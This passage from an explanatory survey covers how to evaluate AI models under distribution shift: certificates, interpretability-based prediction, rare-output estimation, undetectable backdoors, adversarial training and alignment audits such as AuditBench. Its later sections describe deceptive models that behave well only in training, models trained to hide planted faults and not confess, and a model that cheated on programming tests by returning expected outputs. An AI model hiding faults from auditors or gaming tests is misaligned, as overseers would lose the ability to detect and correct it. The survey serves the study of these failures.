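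In the original task, where a quarter of the labels are flipped, conflicts rise from 32.5% to 70%. The best critic still predicts from shape, but its discrepancy is now 37.5 points. The bound is therefore 52.5%, but the true error is 90%. The true discrepancy is still 75 points, so the assumption in step 4 is false. The shift has changed the relation between image and label, and no critic that uses only the images can reproduce that change.

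A real critic might do even worse, because its only input is the model's own features or outputs. If Model B kept no information about shape, its critic could use only colour. Red and green each make up about half of the images before and after the shift, so the discrepancy would be zero and the bound would be 15%, even in the version without flipped labels. Rosenfeld and Garg rely on earlier evidence that a real network's features usually contain much more information than its final answer uses.

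### Algorithms that may refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learning algorithm decline to give a guarantee. The algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled new data, and either rejects or returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- **Soundness:** if it returns a classifier, that classifier's error on the new distribution is at most a chosen *ε*.
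- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it does not reject.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could satisfy the first by always rejecting. Neither condition restricts how the new inputs may differ from the old ones, but in the simplest version, one rule from a known class has to give the right answers on both sets of inputs.

Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of input features. It rejects if any moment up to a certain degree differs noticeably between the training data and the new data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The squared gap between the two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If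 the moments match, a gap that is small on the training data is also small on the new data.

If shape and colour in the two-model task are each coded as +1 or −1, their average product is 0.35 in training and −0.40 under the reversed colours, so the moment test rejects and the evaluator gets no false assurance. The test would also reject many harmless shifts, because completeness guarantees acceptance only if the inputs have not changed. A shift that changed only the images' labels would pass. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee when no single rule fits both distributions, and the error may then be as large as a constant times *λ*, plus *ε*. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid a dependence on *λ*.

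These results are also far from covering modern networks. They apply to rules such as small decision trees, or a threshold on a weighted sum, with training inputs from a few well-understood distributions such as the Gaussian. For some other classes, the option to refuse greatly increases the running time. Klivans and colleagues show that for convex regions in *d* dimensions, the running time must grow exponentially in *d*, while ordinary learning without a shift takes time exponential only in roughly √*d*.

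### When a certificate meets a shift it does not cover

A certificate whose assumption is false usually gives no sign of it. Conformal prediction, a popular method for classifiers, returns a set of possible labels and uses held-out data to make the sets large enough that, for example, 90% of them contain the right one. This works if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out data. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) reports a test in which random noise in every input feature reduced the share of sets containing the right label from about 90% to 55.0%. The sets still held only 1.09 labels on average, so a user would have seen nothing unusual. With a different way of scoring labels, the noise increased the average set size from 1.35 labels to 4.10, which would have warned a user, but only 77.3% of the sets contained the right label.

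*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) reports a larger failure in a setting where an algorithm proposes new designs and a model predicts their quality. The lower bounds on quality were supposed to hold for 90% of the designs but held for only 41.6%, because the calibration ignored how the proposed designs differed from the earlier ones. After a correction for that shift, the bounds held for 99.0%, but the method then certified only 16.7% of the designs.

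Priye and colleagues tested a certificate under several controlled shifts. Their system sorts requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants and passes on those it is unsure about. The certificate required the system to classify correctly at least 90% of the requests it handled itself. About 6% of the requests in the original data fitted none of the system's categories. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, the proportion of handled requests that the system classified correctly fell to 75.3%.

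Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix of requests could correct for this kind of shift. With the exact proportions, precision rose to 93.5%, but the system handled only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it handled 68.7% of requests at 86.7% precision, which still missed the target.

Reweighting cannot help if the requests look the same but the model gets more of them wrong. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on newly labelled requests gave 91.3% precision on 51.7% of the traffic. At 10%, no run produced a certificate. They also tested a monitor that used labels for a random 5% of the traffic. After 2,000 labels, it detected a shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time, so users would have received many wrong answers before anyone noticed.

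If the assumed kind of shift occurs, the statistics can be very reliable. *ShiftBench* (2026) is a benchmark for procedures that, for each group, either certify a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) or abstain. It assumes covariate shift. Across 38 datasets and nine methods, it found no false certifications in 19,600 trials at the boundary, where the true precision is only just too low to justify a certificate. By the zero-failure calculation, the rate of false certification in trials like these is probably below 0.02%. The benchmark's audit also found that weighted conformal prediction, a common method, may certify too readily if its lower bound is used directly to test precision.

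Even a procedure whose certificates are valid may rarely issue one on real data. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes a procedure whose guarantee depends on a model of the shift that the researchers fixed beforehand. On the one real dataset in the paper, the procedure never issued a certificate. It also needed far more data with estimated weights for the shift than with known ones.

### Whether the real shift is in the set

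The central objection to all these guarantees is that nobody can verify that the real shift lies in the set. Before release, the data needed to check this does not exist. After release, unlabelled data shows only how the inputs have changed, which, as the previous section explained, cannot determine accuracy without assumptions. Even the change in the inputs is hard to measure, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from real data as largely an open problem. For Model B, a perfect measurement from images alone would give a distance of 0.270 instead of 0.584, and a certified error of 49.7% instead of 90%.

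One reply is that a certificate can be useful even when *r* is unknown, because it shows how much shift a model can tolerate. An engineer who learns that a detector stays within its limit up to a 167-fold change can compare that figure with the changes past customers saw, and a critic has a specific claim to dispute. This reply seems right for shifts with precedents, such as a different mix of patients. It is little help with a new kind of shift, because nobody knows whether 167 is large for it.

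Developers can also make the assumption true by design. A classifier that converts every image to grey before classifying it is safe against any change that affects only the colours, and no one has to measure how large the change is. Limiting where a driverless car may operate has a similar purpose. Both measures protect only against changes the developers thought of, and the limits on use have to be followed in practice.

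Rosenfeld and Garg reply that some assumptions are easier to judge than others. Apart from sampling error, their assumption holds exactly when the bound does, so every past shift with labels tests it directly. It passed nearly all the tests with ordinary training, and they could predict where it was likely to fail. They concede, citing Hume, that whether to trust a method because it has worked so far is an old philosophical problem. Their benchmarks are all image datasets, and a good record on them is only weak evidence about a shift that reverses a shortcut.

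A fourth reply is to sample the shifts themselves. If a company tests its detector at 29 randomly chosen hospitals and it stays within its limit at every one, the zero-failure calculation gives 95% confidence that it would exceed the limit at no more than 10% of such hospitals. This assumes that the test at each hospital is large enough to be reliable. With five hospitals, the confidence in the same 10% figure is only about 41%. Labelling more slides does not reduce this part of the uncertainty, because each hospital counts as one observation.

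*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Sani and Farnia, 2025) develops this idea for models trained across many clients that keep their data private. It assumes that each client's distribution is drawn at random from a wider distribution over clients. Measurements at the existing clients then yield guarantees for unseen clients of the same network. The guarantees extend to a different network if its distribution over clients is within a permitted distance of the first network's. That distance is again an assumption, but a company with records from several networks can at least check how far apart those have been.

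## Using a model's internal workings to predict its behaviour

Weber and colleagues' certificate cannot tell Model A from Model B, because it depends only on each model's error rate. Anyone who can look inside the two models can tell them apart at once. If shape and colour are each coded as +1 or −1, either model's answer is the sign of

*a* × shape + *b* × colour.

Model A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and Model B has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. From these numbers, an evaluator can work out each model's answer on every image, including untested ones. The evaluator can also tell that only Model B is at risk if the colours reverse, but not whether they will reverse. Garg and colleagues' impossibility result still applies to an evaluator who knows the classifier completely.

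Real networks contain millions or billions of such numbers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of ordinary training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out.

### Whether harmful behaviour leaves traces in training

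Inspecting a network would be much easier if evaluators only had to watch it process its training data. Some alignment researchers argue that this may be enough for the most dangerous failures:

1. Some failures are plain errors. Others are malign, meaning that the model uses its abilities to do something actively bad.
2. Training makes a model competent only by adjusting it to do better on the training data.
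3. A part of the model that never does anything on the training data therefore cannot become competent.
4. So a malign failure has to use machinery that was active in training, under conditions that make it behave badly.

The CoinRun agent fits this argument, because it ran past the moved coin using the same skills as in every training level. But to predict this during training, an inspector would have had to work out whether the agent's internal workings were computing "go to the coin" or "go to the right".

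A thought experiment suggests how that could be possible. Aliens breed humans in a simulation to solve mathematical problems, and the humans comply in every test. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might find that the humans comply only because they expect to die otherwise. The humans already consider escape during training, although they never get the chance. For the argument to apply to neural networks, a model that would behave badly under some condition must already check for that condition in training. This assumption is less certain than step 4.

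The argument allows for a model that is very capable on new inputs, as long as the machinery it uses there also did something in training. One critic had objected that the argument assumes models can't generalise beyond their training data, but accepted this reply. The critic's other objection, that nobody can guarantee inspection tools will show every possible failure in a form people understand, is harder to answer. Defenders of the argument also warn that developers who keep retraining a model to remove visible faults may end up with only hidden ones.

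General-purpose reasoning also makes failures hard to predict, because a capable model may work out a harmful plan for the first time while in use, just as it may work out a new proof. The machinery that produces the plan was active in training, but an inspector would still have to predict which plans it will produce in new circumstances. Inspectors therefore have good reason to begin with the training data, but not to expect that they will recognise a fault there.

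### Checking whether the model still uses the same mechanism

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps to predict its mistakes. One task is to complete texts such as "Ann and Bob were at the shop. Ann gave a book to" with the name mentioned only once, here "Bob". Earlier research had found that language models do this by working out whether that name came first or second. That position is a causal variable, a quantity the model computes from the input and uses to produce its answer.

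To find where a model stores the variable, researchers run the model on two sentences and copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. Suppose the wanted name is second in the Ann and Bob sentence and first in a sentence about Carol and Dan. If copying some part of the activity from the Ann and Bob run into the Carol and Dan run changes the answer from "Carol" to "Dan", that part probably stores the name's position. A search algorithm looks for the part that, when copied, most reliably changes answers in the way expected from the mechanism.

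Huang and colleagues propose two ways of using the variable to predict whether an answer to a new input is correct:

- Counterfactual simulation copies the variable from the new input into runs on several inputs that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the mechanism predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, so the method predicts a correct answer.
- Value probing trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the model's activity. If the classifier is unsure about a new input, the method predicts a wrong answer. This is cheaper, because it needs no extra runs of the model.

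They tested both methods on five tasks, mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To shift the inputs, they changed details that should not matter, such as spelling, language or the currency sign, and chose changes that lowered accuracy. Rewording the names task, for example, reduced accuracy from 98% to 71%.

The table gives results for one shift per task. Each score (the AUC-ROC) is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Arrows point from familiar to shifted inputs. "Confidence" is the best of four versions in each case. The "ordinary probe" is a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, regardless of that activity's causal role.

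| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Who is mentioned once? Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? Examples all from one country | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
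| Multiple-choice exam, with a distracting extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Refuse questions about Harry Potter, reworded | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The ordinary probe did best on familiar questions about prices and Harry Potter, but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the prompts changed. It seems to have learned shortcuts of its own. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts Huang and colleagues tested. It did slightly worse than confidence on the familiar exam questions, probably because they cover 57 subjects and share little except the multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism doesn't explain most of how the model answers them.

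All of these shifts leave the rule for the right answer unchanged, and the researchers took the mechanisms from earlier studies of each task. Model B shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator correctly identifies its mechanism as "colour determines the answer". Counterfactual simulation would then predict that Model B's answers on the shifted images are right, because it detects colour perfectly in every one, but 90% of those answers are wrong. The evaluator could get an earlier warning by looking for the mechanism "shape determines the answer", because copying shape information between images never changes Model B's answers.

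The method also needs many extra runs of the model, so Huang and colleagues did not test it on a model with 70 billion parameters. Its scores rank individual answers but do not give a failure rate.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of how a model works can also reduce the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in their random seeds and were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They all learned to give each number a weight that grows about 3.4 times with each step up in size, so that the largest number gets most of the weight, and then to copy that number to the output.

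There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all of them. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once. For example, the structure of these models guarantees that a model is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers, so only those need to be checked. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case.

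| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the learned method to group cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are the same in every row. Checking only the simpler lists makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers that accuracy by a further 25 points, because the explanation is a simplification and the proof has to allow for every difference between it and what the models do.

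Such differences add up quickly in a proof. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers the output by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. But if a proof can't rule out that they all point the same way, it has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the four matrices that determine the weights on the numbers. The real error was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up inside a network. If so, the problem will be worse in networks with many layers.

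Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter when the simplified picture fitted the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means.

These proofs offer some protection against distribution shift. The largest number in a list doesn't depend on how often the list occurs, so the model is still guaranteed to succeed on every list the proof covers. The 95.3% proof leaves at most 4.7% of lists uncovered, and a shift would have to make these about 21 times as common to remove the guarantee entirely. However, the proof requires an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for the largest of four numbers but which nobody has for a helpful and harmless reply.

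### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Instead of trying to prove that a model never produces a bad output, an evaluator can try to estimate how often it does. The guarantee from 10,000 tests without a failure disappears if a distribution shift makes the failing inputs about 3,300 times as common. If the failure rate were known to be one in a billion, even a millionfold increase would raise it only to 0.1%. But showing a one-in-a-billion rate with random tests would take about three billion tests without a failure.

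In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that need less computation, and compared two approaches. They used transformers with one, two or four layers, and chose target tokens (words or word fragments) that each model produced with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about four billion random inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

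Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target output is more common, and corrects for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the original probability of an input and *q*(*x*) its probability in the new distribution, each input that produces the target counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. An input that is a million times as likely in the new distribution therefore counts as one millionth.

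Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity instead of searching for inputs. The main version splits the activity just before the output into two parts that are uncorrelated in the sample, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the target output is the share of these that would produce it.

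Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still think methods that use internal activity are promising, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability.

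They also suggest using their methods to detect models that behave well only in training. An evaluator would define a distribution wide enough to include every input that might occur in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. These probabilities could be far smaller than any in their experiments. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if every 20-token prompt were equally likely, a fault triggered by only one prompt would have a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Their experiments also covered only inputs with independent tokens and outputs of a single token, whereas real failures are likely to involve long outputs or sequences of actions.

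Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this with an adjustment that requires the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities, because uncorrelated parts of a network's activity need not be independent.

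Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it treats a probability of one in a billion as nine successive steps of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target and generates variations of them. It was less biased than activation extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two were about equally biased in the two-layer model.

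Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton's measure of error was

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1,

where *p* is now the true probability and *q* the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Under such a measure, activation extrapolation can win because it errs on the cautious side. That seems the right preference if the output would be a catastrophe.

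### Calculating behaviour from the weights

Wu and Hilton did this research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since tried to replace sampling altogether. ARC is looking for explanations that an algorithm can use to estimate what a network does, and it does not expect people to read them. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

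ARC has done this for one simple kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They start from the inputs' known distribution, a bell curve, and work out layer by layer roughly how the values inside the network are distributed. They track the averages, how values vary together, and the most important departures from a bell curve. For a network with *n* units in each layer and a small target error *ε*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², while their best method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*². With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

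The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling *N* inputs is nearly useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/*N*. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about the same amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%.

All these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training can make some of the more complicated departures from a bell curve important, and the method would have to identify which ones to track. Extending the method to trained networks is still an open problem, and even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers have not yet managed to interpret.

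In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director describes the larger plan to explain why a model does well on its training data and use the explanation to predict when it will stop doing well under a shift. For example, an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan assumes that all such behaviour has a good explanation and that finding it is not much harder than training the model. The director considers the first assumption very likely to be true and the second less likely than not. The post gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI is "broadly superhuman".

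The post also notes that nobody can yet calculate from the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how many problems it will solve in a randomly generated batch of maths problems, although anyone can find out by running the model on them. Predicting how that number would change under a distribution shift is harder still.

### Faults that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools might overcome the problems of scale and incomplete explanations. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some faults would remain hidden anyway. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism in a classifier that lets anyone with a secret key change the answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The paper has two main results, for inspectors with different kinds of access:

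| | Inspector can only run the model | Inspector can also read the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Classifiers from two simple training methods, one using random Fourier features and one using networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units |
| What the inspector cannot do | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | Tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
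| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are hard |

Both results assume a dishonest trainer and an inspector without the key. They also limit the inspector to efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind, though nobody has proved them.

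For these two training methods, the result about readable weights also limits certificates. If an efficient checker certified honestly trained models noticeably more often than backdoored ones, its verdicts would help tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So any efficient checker must either certify some backdoored models or certify almost no models.

The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces undetectable faults, or that a large language model could contain a fault that is undetectable to an inspector who can read its weights. It is also consistent with the transparency argument. That argument concerns skills that a model acquires through training, whereas the theorem concerns a mechanism that the trainer plants deliberately and that ordinary data almost never triggers.

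To plant the backdoor that goes undetected when the weights are inspected, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who supplied those numbers and could verify the training would be protected against this attack, but not against a trainer who also chooses the training method.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The result assumes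 that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. It does not provide a way to find those examples or to detect that a model has a backdoor.

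## Searching for hidden faults, and what a clean search shows

Evaluators can search for inputs that trigger a backdoor or another hidden fault. If a long search finds none, the strength of the evidence in the model's favour depends on how often such searches find a fault when there is one.

### What the search looks for

No model can always be right, so a search for any wrong answer will always succeed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed looking for unacceptable behaviour instead, and Evan Hubinger adopts the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A standard of acceptable behaviour has to meet two conditions:

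1. If the model always behaves acceptably and also does well on average, its developers can be happy.
2. Requiring the model always to behave acceptably does not make a hard task much harder.

Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. For example, a chatbot may get a sum wrong but may not deceive its user. Because a model is allowed to be unhelpful, it can avoid deception even on questions it can't answer, so it is reasonable to demand no failures at all.

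Developers can penalise unacceptable behaviour during ordinary training, but this only improves the model's average behaviour on the training distribution. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or a program) searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably. The developers then train the model on those inputs, and the adversary searches again.

A model that fails at random is hard to catch even if use exactly resembles training. Hubinger considers a model with a fixed but unknown chance of failing at each step, and treats all values of that chance as equally likely beforehand. After *m* acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one failure in *n* steps of use is

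*n* ÷ (*m* + *n* + 1).

After 10,000 acceptable steps, this is about 1% for the next 100 steps, 50% for the next 10,000 and 99% for the next million.

### Describing an input that nobody can produce

Some triggers are much easier to recognise than to produce. In an example of Christiano's that Hubinger repeats, a deceptive model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary who can't factor the number can't write the input. The input might still appear in use eventually, after someone publishes the factors. A simpler trigger could be a date after the end of training.

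Christiano's relaxed form of adversarial training therefore asks the adversary only to describe a class of inputs, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such descriptions need limits. "Any input that would make the model want to kill everyone" would count against every model, including one that never meets such an input. Hubinger deals with this by weighting each description by how likely it is to apply. For any description *D*,

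probability of unacceptable behaviour in use ≥ probability that *D* fits an input × probability of unacceptable behaviour when *D* fits.

The adversary looks for the description that makes the right-hand side largest. A description that almost never applies then adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The second factor is hard to estimate because it concerns inputs that nobody can write, so the model can't be run on them. An overseer has to work out from the model's internals what it would do, so the method depends on the interpretability tools of the previous section and has their limits. Hubinger's main reason for hope is that a trigger can affect a model only if the model can detect it. An overseer who has all the information the model has should therefore be able to ask about that trigger. But a model that is harmless now may become deceptive once it has more information or more computing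 time, and the overseer would have to foresee that too.

Anthropic's *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026) searches for categories of ordinary user queries that reliably make a model act out of character. Finding such a category is more informative than finding a single bad answer, because it can show that the failure rate is high across a whole group of inputs.

### An early test of adversarial training

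Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried the unrelaxed method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters had to block any fourth sentence that introduced a physical injury, and each injury it missed counted as a catastrophe.

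The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote examples that fooled it. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier with the new examples.

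| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool the classifier, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to fool the classifier, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a test on ordinary examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The low miss rate on ordinary examples came mainly from a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked anything it estimated had more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, including roughly a quarter of the harmless examples. Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. The classifier had only two misses on the ordinary test before adversarial training, so that test could hardly have detected an improvement.

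People disagreed about whether doubling the search time was a success. Critics had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure. They also suspected that the first doubling is the easiest. The researchers answered that they had made more progress on finding failures than on preventing them, and that a small classifier could not learn much from about 4,900 tool-assisted examples.

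The researchers later agreed that their first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of them took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of injury. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died earlier, and the researchers suspected that the classifier had largely learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, a longer search time shows that one kind of attack has become harder, but it is much weaker evidence of how many failures remain.

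The task was also an imperfect test of acceptability. A small classifier can miss an injury because it isn't capable enough to interpret the sentence, which is an honest mistake by Christiano's standard. The researchers later recommended tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe.

### Auditing models with planted faults

In an alignment audit, the auditor searches a trained model for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing what to look for. To measure how often such searches succeed, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 known faults in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

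The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. The *AuditBench* announcement puts the rate at about 9% of test prompts for models trained on conversations and 51% for those trained on documents. The researchers therefore used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder one used only example answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession produced 56 models.

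The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess to be right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 audits.

Three of the tools get a model to write something other than an ordinary chat reply. Text completion gives it raw text to continue, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of its answer. In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results.

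| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The way a model was trained mattered as much as the tool used to audit it. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations with the stronger version, they succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The best tool averaged 58.0% overall and found the fault in about 85% of audits of models trained on documents, which implies about 31%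 for models trained on conversations. Text completion resembles training on documents, so much of this tool's success may come from how the researchers planted the faults.

Tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. One reader of the announcement found this surprising, because that training targeted only what the models said. Another replied that the result is evidence against current tools, but much weaker evidence against inspecting a model's internals in general.

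### Evidence that an auditor fails to use

Several tools produced good evidence that did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

Auditing agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the audits where the agent had a tool for completing text one prompt at a time, the agent never used it. The batch version reliably revealed certain behaviours in models trained on documents, but agents with the single-prompt version found them in only about 15% of audits.

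Tools can also distract the agents using them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

The third cause is that agents can have useful evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. An interpretability tool showed that features related to competitive programming were active in the model, which was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

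An agent that did follow up a hint could do much better. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered the behaviour of the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. When the agent used batched user sampling, which makes the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

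The project also produced an unplanned fault. An automated check of about 11,000 audit transcripts found that in a fifth of them the model had continued past its own answer and written the user's reply too. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the data for the stronger training against confession, corrected the data and repeated the experiments. So a search can find unplanned faults, at least when they are as common as this one.

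### How much a clean audit lowers the probability of a fault

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, so the probability that any one of them does is 10%. An audit with *AuditBench*'s best tool would find 58 of the 100. If it never raises a false alarm, 942 models pass, and 42 of them are faulty. A model that passes therefore still has a 4.5% probability of a fault. In general, if *π* is the probability of a fault before the audit and *d* is the chance that the audit finds an existing fault,

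probability of a fault after a clean audit = *π*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *πd*).

| Success rate taken from | Chance of finding a fault | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% | 43.8% |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% | 39.2% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% | 11.8% |

To bring the probability down from 10% to 1%, an audit would have to find about 91% of faults.

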